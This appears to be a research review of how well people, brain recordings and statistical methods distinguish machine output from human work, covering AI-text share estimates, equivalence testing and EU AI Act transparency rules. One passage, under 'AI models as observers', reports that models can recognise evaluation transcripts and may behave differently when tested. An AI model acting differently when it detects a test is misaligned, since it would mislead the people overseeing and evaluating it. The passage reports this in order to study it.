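An average accuracy of 56% could come from judges who all do slightly better than guessing, from a group in which 12% are always right and the rest guess, or from a group in which 56% are always right and 44% are always wrong.

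Combining studies can hide such differences a second time. Two studies in which people are right 85% and 27% of the time also average 56%, although people distinguished the items in both. Stockner and colleagues found that results varied widely between studies. Diel and colleagues' results varied with the measure used. Their accuracy figures averaged slightly above 50%, but the odds ratios corresponded to an accuracy of 39%, significantly below chance, and the d′ values did not differ significantly from zero. Each measure was probably based on a different set of results.

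Ramos avoided this problem by not calculating a combined average. Accuracy in the 30 studies ranged from 28% to 100%, although the 100% came from just two poetry critics. The 28% came from 20 university instructors who had to recognise machine translations from English into Arabic. Ramos correctly lists this among the studies that give no reason to think people do better than chance, but 28% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. The instructors may have had the labels reversed, or they may have answered "human" most of the time. Their answers about human translations would show which explanation is right.

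Ramos also notes that most of the studies report only the share of correct answers across all participants. Researchers would have to publish each person's score to show whether the participants were guessing or disagreeing.

### Brain responses

Some researchers look for differences in brain activity as well as in people's verdicts. Moshel, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Are you for real?*, used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A program could use these recordings to identify whether someone was looking at a real or an AI-generated face. A later conference abstract, *Neural Signatures of Real and AI-Generated Face Perception*, reports that this was possible from about 150 milliseconds after the face appeared, although people's own verdicts in such studies are often close to chance.

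A newer study, *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces* (Proverbio and Dosaikina, 2026), supports this. Its main finding, according to the University of Milano-Bicocca's summary, *Artificial faces*, is that people's brains responded differently to AI faces even when the people did not recognise them as artificial.

*Human brains implicitly and rapidly distinguish AI from human voices* found that listeners' brain activity differed between AI and human voices within 134 to 176 milliseconds. The listeners were trying to memorise the speakers' names, and nobody had asked them who was human. This difference appeared more than a second before the difference between confident and doubtful tones of voice. These results suggest that a flat tone, which listeners often say gives AI voices away, plays a smaller part than they think. People's explanations of their verdicts may therefore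 be an unreliable guide to what they noticed.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured both brain activity and accuracy in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*. Thirty Mandarin speakers judged 297 sentences, a third spoken by three people and the rest by AI copies of their voices. The listeners then heard labelled recordings for about 12 minutes and judged another 297 sentences. Their d′, a measure of how well they told human from AI speech, rose from 0.38 before the training to 0.54 afterwards, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.087 after correction for multiple comparisons).

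The team also measured how brain activity followed the changing loudness of each sentence. This measure did not differ significantly between the kinds of speech before training, but afterwards it did, at about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues conclude that training changed the listeners' brain responses even though they still could not tell the voices apart.

Their accuracy figures do not support the second half of that conclusion. A d′ of 0.38 is low, equivalent to about 58% correct for someone who favours neither answer, but here it was almost nine standard errors above zero. The listeners could therefore tell the voices apart slightly better than chance before training, when the brain measure did not distinguish them. Since everyone received the training, the later change in brain activity could also have come from hearing so many sentences. Other analyses of the brain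 recordings found little difference between the voices even after training.

Brain recordings can show that a difference between real and generated items affects people, but not whether they overlook the difference or notice it and mislabel the items. Researchers who find a brain response alongside an average accuracy of 50% should therefore check for a split group, with some individual d′ values far above zero and others far below. The programs used to analyse the recordings also have an advantage over the people judging the items, because researchers train them with the correct labels.

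### AI models as observers

Language models can also be the judges, and they do not respond to the same differences as people. When Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o judge their articles, it recognised all 30 that GPT-4o had written but only 7% of those that o1-pro had written to seem human, while the experts' majority vote caught every one. This matters for safety tests that place a model in an invented situation, because a model that detects the test may behave differently than it would in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models and people to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 against a human baseline of 0.92, where the score is the chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. People did better overall, but a model may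 still notice details that they miss, so a high realism rating from people does not show that a scenario will seem real to the model.

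## Can one know that a collection contains machine output without knowing which items?

The students who mistook simulated crowds for real ones saw the difference but mislabeled which was which. Even a person who gets the labels right may be unable to say which items are machine output, if each item contains too little evidence for a reliable verdict. But weak evidence adds up over many items, so that person may still be almost certain that the collection contains machine output.

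### Many items from one source

Take a judge who is right about 55% of single texts, whether a person or a program wrote them. The judge reads 100 texts that all come from one source, gives a verdict on each and goes with the majority. On average 55 verdicts will be right, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority names the correct source about 84% of the time. With 400 texts the average is 220 and the standard deviation about 10, and the majority is right about 98% of the time. For n texts and an accuracy of p on each,

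probability that the majority is right ≈ Φ(√n (p − ½) / √(p(1 − p))).

A majority vote ignores how strong each impression was. An accuracy of 55% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25, and averaging the impressions from n texts multiplies d′ by √n. A judge who averaged 100 impressions would therefore have a d′ of 2.5 and be right about 90% of the time.

These figures assume that the judge's mistakes on different texts are independent, which they often aren't. If one person with a formal style wrote all 100 texts, a judge who takes formality as a sign of a machine will get most of them wrong, and more texts by the same person won't help. Even a correlation of 0.05 between verdicts would keep the majority's accuracy at roughly two thirds, however many texts the judge read.

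*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) argues that if human and machine writing differ at all, a good enough detector can tell them apart given enough independent samples, such as the thousands of posts a Twitter account may have. Some researchers had argued that detection becomes impossible as the total variation distance between the two kinds of writing shrinks, but the paper replies that this holds only for a fixed amount of text. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that more samples are not always available. Anyone can prompt a chatbot again, but a teacher with one essay from each student can't collect more.

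### A few machine items among many

Most collections are mixed, and machine items may be rare. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, analysed a general version of this problem. Every item has a score, which here could measure how machine-like it seems. Ordinary scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a collection of n items, a fraction n^(−β) may have scores that are higher by

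√(2r log n),

where log is the natural logarithm. A larger β makes the shifted items rarer, and a larger r makes them stand out more. With a million items and a β of 0.7, about 63 are shifted.

For any β between ½ and ¾, a statistician can detect that shifted items are present if r is above β − ½. Identifying which items are shifted requires r to be above β, a boundary that *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011) credits to Donoho and Jin. When β is 0.7, detection is therefore possible once r exceeds 0.2, but identification is possible only once r exceeds 0.7. For a million items, these values correspond to shifts of about 2.4 and 4.4 standard deviations.

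Both boundaries describe what happens as the collection grows without limit. Donoho and Jin warn that the samples needed close to the detection boundary "can become enormous". In practice, 63 items with a shift of 2.4 would go unnoticed among a million.

The gap is clearer at a shift of 3.4, about halfway between the boundaries. Among a million ordinary items, about three would score above 4.5 by chance, but if the collection also had 63 shifted items, about 12 in total would. Ordinary items alone would produce that many in only about 2 of 10,000 collections, so the collection almost certainly contains shifted items. But a list of everything above 4.5 would miss about 54 of the 63. Lowering the cutoff to 3.4 would catch half of the shifted items, but also some 340 ordinary ones.

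The gap exists because the two tasks need different evidence. A statistician can detect that some items are shifted just by showing that there are more high scores than chance would produce, and several shifted items can contribute to that excess. Identifying a particular shifted item is harder because its own score has to be higher than the scores ordinary items reach by chance. Among a million ordinary items, the highest score is usually almost five standard deviations above the mean.

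Donoho and Jin's test works without advance knowledge of how many items are shifted or how far. It develops an idea that the statistician John Tukey taught with a story about a young psychologist, who is proud of 11 significant results from 250 tests until a senior colleague remarks that chance alone would give 12.5. For each cutoff, the test compares the share of items above it with the share α that chance would put there:

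√n (share above the cutoff − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

The test statistic is the largest excess of high scores, in standard deviations, over a range of cutoffs. In one of Donoho and Jin's simulations, 1,000 of a million items had a shift of about 2.04. On average, about 305 scores in such a collection exceed 3.5, compared with about 233 if no items were shifted, an excess of nearly five standard deviations. Three quarters of those 305 items are unshifted.

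The calculation depends heavily on knowing how ordinary items score. If ordinary scores were spread just 2% more widely than assumed, about 300 would lie above 3.5 even with no shifted items. Researchers who look for AI text in real collections face this problem because they have to estimate what people would have written without AI.

### The share of AI text in peer reviews

A researcher can also estimate how much of a collection is machine-made. Let h be the share of human texts that contain a certain word, m the share of machine texts that contain it, and c the share in the mixed collection. Then

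machine share = (c − h) / (m − h).

If a word appears in 10% of human texts, 30% of machine texts and 12% of the collection, one can infer that a tenth of the collection is machine-made. But the word is poor evidence that any single text is machine-made, because people wrote nine of every 12 texts that contain it.

A judge's verdicts can replace the word, even if the judge has the labels reversed. Suppose the judge answers "machine" for 69% of human texts, 31% of machine texts and 65.2% of the collection. The estimated machine share is then (65.2 − 69) / (31 − 69), which is again a tenth. The researcher needs reference samples with known labels to measure the first two rates.

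Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied a fuller version of this method to peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess papers submitted to a conference. Their human reference was about 40,000 reviews from the 2018 to 2022 rounds of ICLR, a machine learning conference. For the machine reference, they gave a language model the papers and the reviewing instructions. They recorded which adjectives occurred in each sentence and calculated how probable that set of adjectives was in human writing, P(x), and in machine writing, Q(x). They then chose the share α that maximises

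Σ log((1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)),

where the sum runs over all the sentences. Nobody has to classify a single sentence.

The team tested the method on mixtures in which they knew the true share of machine text. Its error stayed below 2.4 percentage points, whereas the best detector that classified texts one at a time was off by up to 11.2 points. They then estimated the share of sentences that a language model had written or substantially changed.

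| Conference | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% |

The true figures before ChatGPT should be close to zero, so the middle column indicates roughly how large the method's error is. Reviews for 15 Nature-branded journals showed no significant rise.

Liang and colleagues' method counted text as machine writing when a language model had expanded it from a reviewer's outline, but its estimates barely changed when the model had only corrected grammar. They therefore do not conclude that reviewers had ChatGPT write whole reviews. The estimates were higher for reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, and lower for those that contained "et al.", a sign that the reviewer had cited other work. The method can thus show which groups of reviews contain more AI text without identifying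 any one reviewer who used it.

### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, needed no machine-written reference texts. They borrowed the idea of excess mortality, which compares deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. Using 15.1 million abstracts, they extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how often it would appear in 2024. The word "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, so language models had processed at least 5.2% of abstracts if nothing else had changed the word's use.

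Combining words raised this minimum. A set of 291 rare style words gave 13.6% and a separate set of ten common ones gave 13.4%, so the team concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. For comparison, the share of abstracts with words such as "covid" and "pandemic" was 6.9 points higher than expected at its peak in 2021.

The team says that its analysis cannot identify individual abstracts. That is true of most abstracts, but for a time those containing "delves" were an exception. If language models caused the 28-fold rise in its use, about 27 in 28 of the 2024 abstracts containing "delves" would not have used the word otherwise. As in Donoho and Jin's model, a few extreme items may be identifiable even when most of the shifted ones are not.

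### The newest estimates

Later studies put the share much higher. In December 2025, half of the biomedical abstracts examined by Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, contained the word "these", against 33% expected from the trend of 2018 to 2022. The excess is 17 points, but some machine-edited abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. Since m cannot exceed 1, the machine share is at least

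(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.25.

Holzwarth and colleagues then used word sets large enough that nearly every machine-edited text would contain at least one of the words, and treated the resulting minimum as an estimate. They found signs of AI assistance in 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025.

The figure for full papers may be too high. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) applied the same method to full astronomy papers using neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which language models would not be expected to overuse. It still indicated that 51% of papers were AI-assisted, more than the 47% it gave for the real marker words. Papers had grown longer, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. The biomedical estimate for abstracts is less open to this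 objection, because it hardly changed when Holzwarth and colleagues limited each abstract to 255 words.

Saad and Ting instead counted marker words relative to length. They used papers from before 2020 as their reference for human writing, and 392 papers whose authors disclosed using a language model as their reference for assisted writing. They estimate that 54% of astronomy papers from 2025 and 87% of those from the first half of 2026 contain traces of AI assistance. Under other assumptions about how human vocabulary would have changed after 2020, the estimate for 2025 rose to as much as 80%. They chose not to publish a probability for each paper because they had built the model to describe the whole literature, not to judge individual papers.

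Detectors that judge texts one at a time give lower figures. *MELD* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 25.4% of the text from papers on the preprint server arXiv in the first seven months of 2026, up from 4.1% in 2023. The comparison with astronomy is rough, since the detector covered many fields and scored sections, not whole papers. Light editing may also lower the figure, because it may leave too little evidence in one section for a detector to flag, even when the traces are obvious across thousands of papers.

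A single text is easier to identify as machine output if a model wrote almost all of it. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a classifier on reviews from 2021 and machine-written imitations. It flagged two of 3,824 ICLR reviews from 2022 and 2023, but about 20% of ICLR reviews and 12% of *Nature Communications* reviews from 2025. They think these figures leave out many reviews that people wrote and then polished with AI.

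### Are people starting to write like chatbots?

All these estimates attribute extra marker words to AI tools, but people may have picked up the words and started using them in their own writing. Kobak and colleagues concede that their method cannot tell the two apart. Some of the change may not come from AI, since *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) found that almost all of the 21 words it studied were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared. Extending the earlier trend accounts for a steady rise, but not for one that would have sped up without AI.

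Speech offers a way to check whether people have adopted chatbots' words themselves, because they can't paste text into an unscripted conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts. They predicted how often "delve" would have been used without ChatGPT, based on other words whose use had followed a similar course before its release. In science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release, use of "delve" was about 44% above the prediction. In an experiment with 496 people, a chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

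*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a smaller effect in unscripted speech, where the use of most AI-associated words rose moderately but the use of "delve" did not rise significantly. It also notes that, without a comparison group, nobody can be sure that language models caused the change.

People do seem to be adopting some of these words, but a rise of 44% is tiny beside the 28-fold jump of "delves" in abstracts. Changing habits therefore can't account for the evidence that the literature contains AI-assisted text, but they could greatly change the estimated share. Using one set of 251 marker words, Holzwarth and colleagues found at least one of the words in 95% of full papers from 2025 and estimated that 68% of the papers were AI-assisted. That estimate implies that about 84% of papers written without AI assistance would contain a marker word. If changing habits had raised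 that figure to 90%, the estimated AI-assisted share would fall to 50%.

Writers also avoid words known as signs of AI, which pushes the estimates down. According to *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in abstracts after March and April 2024, around the time researchers identified them as typical of ChatGPT. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that "delve" fell sharply in 2025. The word also later dropped below its predicted level in podcasts. Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted astronomy papers used marker words at 3.5 times the human rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026. Tracking "delve" alone would therefore give the false impression that scientists were abandoning AI when its use was spreading.

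### Why single ratings cannot certify a stream

A program can pass every test on single items and still produce a stream of output that is easy to recognise. If a certain phrase occurred in one of every 1,000 human product reviews and one of every 100 written by a program, and the reviews were otherwise identical, a judge who knew this and saw one review at a time would be right 50.45% of the time. An experimenter would need nearly 100,000 verdicts to have a good chance of showing that this is better than guessing, so almost any rating study would find that people can't tell the reviews apart.

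A shop that receives 1,000 independent reviews from one source would expect the phrase to appear about once if people wrote them and about ten times if the program did. The shop would be right about 98% of the time if it answered "program" whenever the phrase appeared five or more times. Other differences, such as the narrow range of answers from some simulated populations, exist only across a collection.

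Ratings of single reviews are therefore relevant to a customer who reads one review, but they can't show what the shop could detect. That would require a test on batches of the size the shop sees. If a batch mixed human and program reviews, the shop might learn that a tenth came from the program and still have no good reason to delete any particular one, because even a review with the telltale phrase would be about as likely to come from a person as from the program.

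## What evidence would show that machine output passes as human?

"Passes as human" can mean at least four different claims, each of which needs its own evidence. For example, a customer who reads one review and a shop that receives a thousand may reach opposite conclusions about the same program and both be right.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| *Taken for human*: this audience takes the output for human in these conditions | how often that audience calls the output human, beside how often it calls human work human | the audience calls the output human clearly less often than human work |
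| *Indistinguishable to this audience*: these people cannot tell it from human output | an average close to guessing, individual scores no more spread out than guessing would produce, and a label-free score close to guessing | a consistent difference in responses, in either direction |
| *Undetectable*: no available method can tell | failure of the best experts, programs and tests on whole collections | one method that works on new items |
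| *Fit to replace human data* for a stated purpose | nearly the same answer from machine data as from human data | an answer different enough to change the decision |

Judges in the three-party Turing test usually took GPT-4.5 for the human, even though, as a group, they could tell it apart from people. Simulated survey answers may be easy to recognise but still help estimate an average once a researcher has corrected them against real answers.

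If output were undetectable, the other three claims would also be true of it. If no method can tell two collections apart, no audience can either, and no analysis can give different answers for them, because different answers would be a way to tell them apart.

Undetectability is the hardest claim to support. Pagan and colleagues treat classifier accuracy near 50% as a sign of successful mimicry, but such a result would show only that one classifier had failed, and a better one might still succeed.

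Raters' failure to tell simulated answers from real ones is evidence that the simulated answers pass as human. Hullman and colleagues describe studies that also present it as support for using the simulation in research, which is a different claim. They also describe a more direct comparison of simulated and real answers, in which researchers simulated 1,000 people from in-depth interviews. The simulations reproduced those people's answers to a large American survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The repeat survey provides a human baseline, since people don't always answer the same way twice. The result covers only the questions in that survey.

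### Why "no better than chance" is not enough

In 17 of the 30 studies that Ramos reviewed, the researchers doubted that people could recognise AI content better than chance. Accuracy in those 17 ranged from 28% to 67%. The 67% came from six athletes and coaches judging half-marathon training plans. Treating the number of people as the sample size, as Ramos does, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 90% for that figure. Chow and colleagues found a lower accuracy, 61%, but they tested 250 people and concluded that some people can consistently tell real faces from AI ones.

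A result that does not differ significantly from chance may mean that the judges were guessing or that the study was too small. *SCOOTER* (2025) warns that researchers cannot assume photographs subtly altered to fool an image classifier are indistinguishable from real ones just because people's ratings of the two do not differ significantly. The mistake is common. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all relied on a nonsignificant result.

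*SLIDEFORGE* (2026) describes a program that reconstructs presentation slides in editable form. Judges called 10.7% of the program's slides AI-generated, compared with 23.6% of the human originals. The difference was not significant (p = 0.18), and the paper correctly concludes that there is no evidence that the program's slides are easier to recognise as machine-made. However, the judges may still have been able to tell the two apart but reversed the labels. The rates correspond to a d′ of about −0.5, and the p-value implies a 90% interval for the gap that runs from roughly 3 points higher for the program's slides to 28 points higher for the human originals.

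Even exactly 50% accuracy in a huge sample would not establish any of the four claims. If half the items are machine-made, judges who answer "machine" every time are right half the time but never take the output for human. A group that can tell the two kinds of item apart but splits evenly over which kind is machine-made also averages 50%. People's guesses about origin also don't measure what a classifier could detect or whether the output would give a researcher the right answer.

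### Testing for a difference too small to matter

An *equivalence test* can show that accuracy is close to 50%, though no experiment can show that it is exactly 50%. Lakens traces the method to drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheap new drug works as well as an existing one. The researcher first chooses a margin, such as five percentage points, then looks for evidence against the assumption that accuracy is at least that far from 50%. In an ordinary test, the assumption would be that judges are guessing.

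The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one to reject accuracies of 45% or less and the other to reject accuracies of 55% or more. If each test has a 5% error rate, both reject when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

Suppose that judges really are guessing and that a researcher wants a 90% chance of passing. The remaining 10% chance of failure splits equally between the two ends. A single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of 0.25, so the number of independent judgements needed is

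n = (z(0.95) + z(0.95))² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 3.29² × 100 ≈ 1,082.

With that many judgements, the study passes if observed accuracy is between 47.5% and 52.5%. If true accuracy were 52%, which is still inside the margin, the researcher would need about 2,400 judgements for the same chance of passing. With fewer than 271 judgements, even an observed accuracy of exactly 50% would fail. The Finnish test of ChatGPT had 36 games, so no result could have shown equivalence at this margin.

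Judgements are rarely independent. If each judge gives m of them, and any two by the same judge have a correlation of ρ, the researcher has to multiply the total by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each person makes 20 judgements and the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and the total rises to about 2,110 judgements from 106 people. Repeated items cause the same problem. If 1,082 people all judge the same pair of essays, the researcher learns almost nothing about the program beyond that pair.

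A very large study can find a real but negligible difference. If judges are right in 51.5% of 10,000 independent judgements, their accuracy differs significantly from 50% but is well within five points of it.

Unlike most studies, *BEAGLE* (2026) includes an equivalence test. The paper describes a program that simulates beginners learning to code. Seventy-one people each watched 12 replays of code being written and said whether the writer was a student or an AI. They called 62.2% of the real replays and 56.6% of the simulated ones real, and were right 52.8% of the time. The equivalence test passed with a margin of ±0.3 in d′, or about six percentage points of accuracy on either side of chance. It would have failed with a margin of five points, because the 90% interval for accuracy runs from 50.0% to 55.6%.

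The calculation also treats all 852 verdicts as independent. If correct answers by the same person had a correlation of only 0.02, the test would narrowly fail at the paper's chosen margin. The paper's conclusion that the replays are "perceptually indistinguishable" from real ones therefore depends on that margin and on the assumption that the verdicts are independent.

### What an equivalence test on the average misses

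A study in which 1,082 people each judge one pair has a 90% chance of passing if everyone picks at random. It has the same chance if half the population always picks the human item and the other half always picks the machine item.

Researchers therefore have to test whether each judge is consistent, which requires many items per judge. If n is the number of pairs that each person judges and the average is near 50%, then

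typical distance from 50% ≈ √(variance of the judges' accuracies − 1/(4n)).

The term 1/(4n) is the variance that guessing alone would produce. This distance needs its own margin. A researcher with 100 judges would need each to assess roughly 50 pairs, or 5,000 in all, to have a 90% chance of showing that the distance is below five points. For a margin of ten points, each judge would need to assess about 14 pairs.

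In the *BEAGLE* study, one participant who said that real students "follow clear thinking patterns" was right about only a third of 12 replays. That person may have had the labels reversed, but someone guessing at random would do that badly about one time in five.

### A protocol

A study that aims to support any of the first three claims in the table could follow these steps.

1. State the claim, the audience, the conditions and the margins before collecting data. Anyone who chooses a margin afterwards can make it wide enough to pass.
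2. Choose judges who suit the claim. Ordinary readers can show whether ordinary readers take a text for human. A claim that nobody can tell requires experienced judges and trained classifiers, and a claim about one person's style requires people who know that person.
3. Draw many human and machine items at random, matched in topic and length, so that the result applies to the program and not just to its best work. The people who supply the human items must behave normally. Rahimov and colleagues point out that in one large online game, some players deliberately answered as an AI would.
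4. Mix human and machine items, and report how often judges call each kind human. The rate for machine items alone cannot separate a convincing program from trusting judges.
5. Use two-sided tests, because judges who call machine items human too often have also noticed a difference.
6. Give each judge many items and publish every judge's score, so that readers can see whether the group is split.
7. Add a label-free task, which can reveal a difference whatever labels people use. It needs more trials, because people score lower on such tasks.
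8. Give a random half of the judges feedback, then test everyone on new items. If accuracy rises only in the feedback group, the output may not pass for long once people learn the answers.
9. Include a weak machine, as Jones and Bergen did with ELIZA, to check that the judges can catch something. Use separate judges for this, because good imitations may seem more human beside poor ones. A quiz on the instructions and a bonus for correct answers, both of which Rahimov and colleagues used, also help to ensure that people try.

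If the audience will see many outputs, the judges should see them in batches, because the weak evidence in each item adds up. To show that the output can replace human data, researchers would have to run the intended analysis on both and compare the results.

### An imagined study

Suppose a company says that its program writes restaurant reviews that pass as human. Researchers recruit 200 people who regularly read such reviews. Each person judges 20 human and 20 machine reviews, drawn from large collections and shown one at a time. Each person then looks for the odd one out in 15 sets of three reviews (3,000 sets in total). Finally, they each judge 40 new reviews, half of them with feedback. The researchers have set a margin of five points for average accuracy and another of five points for the typical judge's distance from 50%.

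| Measure | Expected from guessing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews called human | same as for the program | 61% |
| Program's reviews called human | same as for human reviews | 62% |
| Average accuracy | 50% | 49.5% (90% interval 47.4–51.6%) |
| Standard deviation of judges' accuracies | 8 points | 18 points |
| Odd-one-out score | 33% | 39% |
| Second round, no feedback | 50% | 50% |
| Second round, with feedback | 50% | 62% |
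| Weak program's reviews called human (separate judges) | same as for human reviews | 15% |

The average score passes the equivalence test, but the judges' scores vary far more than guessing would explain. The typical distance from 50% is √(18² − 8²), or about 16 points, so many people were right about two thirds of the time and many others about one third. The odd-one-out score also indicates that judges could tell machine output from human output, since it is more than six standard errors above guessing and about what judges with this sensitivity should achieve.

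Judges who scored below 40% in the first round averaged 33% in the second without feedback and 65% with it. Most of those given feedback had probably already seen the difference between human and machine output and switched their labels, although some may have learned new cues.

The study supports the claim that these readers take the program's reviews for human about as often as they do real ones. It refutes the claim that the readers cannot tell the two apart. It also refutes the claim that the program's reviews are undetectable, because the readers' judgments can be used to detect them once someone corrects the labels.

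The study provides no evidence about whether the program's reviews could replace real ones. To use them to predict which restaurants customers would like, the company would have to compare the program's ranking of restaurants with one from real customers.

### What the law asks

Legal rules often depend on what a person would believe. The European Union's AI Act defines a deep fake as an AI-generated or AI-altered image, sound recording or video that resembles existing people, things, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Anyone who uses AI professionally to make one must disclose that it is artificial, with an exception for some police work and a lighter duty for art and satire.

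This definition concerns whether people take the output for real, not whether they can tell it apart from real recordings. If viewers can separate StyleGAN2-like faces from photographs but think the AI faces are the photographs, the maker of those faces would still have the duty. That would be true even if a classifier could detect them.

The wording "a person" also makes an average a poor guide. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) advise against judging deep fakes by a hypothetical average viewer. Content may qualify if it would mislead only one part of the foreseeable audience, such as children or elderly people, and the maker need not intend to deceive anyone. Context also matters, because cinema audiences don't expect special effects to be authentic. A study for this purpose should therefore report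 how often each group takes the output for real in the setting where people will see it. Reporting how often each group takes real images for real would help explain the result, but viewers who believe everything they see can still be misled. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The relevant test for chatbots is whether people identify them correctly. The current text of Article 50, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires providers to design these systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission's guidelines limit this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the audience. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers may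 qualify for the exception, but a chatbot on a public help desk does not if users may take its replies for a person's.

To rely on the exception, a provider would need evidence that users identify the chatbot as a machine. Evidence that they can tell it apart from people would not be enough, because they may still mistake the chatbot for the person. A Turing test may also overstate how obvious a chatbot is, because the judges know that a machine may be present. In one study in Ramos's review, accuracy was 85% when participants knew beforehand that their chat partner might be an AI and 52% when they did not. That study had only 21 participants, but the guidelines also say that people who know chatbots exist may still not recognise one.

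Under a separate duty, providers must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text so that machines can detect them, as far as this is technically feasible. This makes undetectable output illegal in many cases. The mark does not replace a label for people, so an image that complies with the marking rule and looks entirely real to viewers can still need a visible notice. None of these rules covers whether machine output can replace human data.

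These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, except that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Cobalt, a law firm, notes that the amendments of July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but not the August date. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

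### The cost of testing

The basic equivalence test is cheap for short texts, though developers may object that they can't run such a study for every new version of a model. If a verdict takes 20 seconds and judges earn $15 an hour, 1,082 verdicts cost about $90. Conversations cost more. Rahimov and colleagues paid the judge and the hidden human up to $1 each per game, so 1,082 games would cost up to about $2,200, before the recruitment website's fees. Testing whether each judge is consistent could require 5,000 games, which would cost up to $10,000 and take each of 100 judges more than seven hours.

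Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements a study needs. Lakens suggests that where nothing else determines the margin, researchers can use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That makes a study feasible, but the margin then depends on those resources rather than on how large a difference would matter to the audience.

Language models can serve as cheap judges. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) used two of them to compare AI-written exam questions with questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and found the two sets equivalent on some criteria but not on others. Such results describe the models' ratings, so they cannot replace human judgments in a claim about what people notice.

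A small study can still report something exact. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own processing, gives the tightest margin that its data support instead of a pass or fail. For accuracy, this is

tightest margin = |accuracy − 50%| + 1.645 × standard error.

If 50 of 100 independent verdicts are correct, the margin is 8.2 points. It is 5.6 points for the *BEAGLE* data, if those verdicts are independent, and about 15 for the Finnish games. Readers can then decide whether the margin is small enough for their purpose. Because the figure describes only the average, a report should add that the group may be split, unless the researchers have tested for a split.

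Full testing makes the most sense before a company or researcher publicly claims that people cannot tell machine output from human work. During development, a simple rating can show which of two versions people find more believable, or how often they take the output for human. Suppose 50 people each read one machine-written message and 29 of them call it human. The developer can report a rate of 58%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 71%, for readers and messages like these, but cannot claim that readers are unable to tell the messages from human ones.
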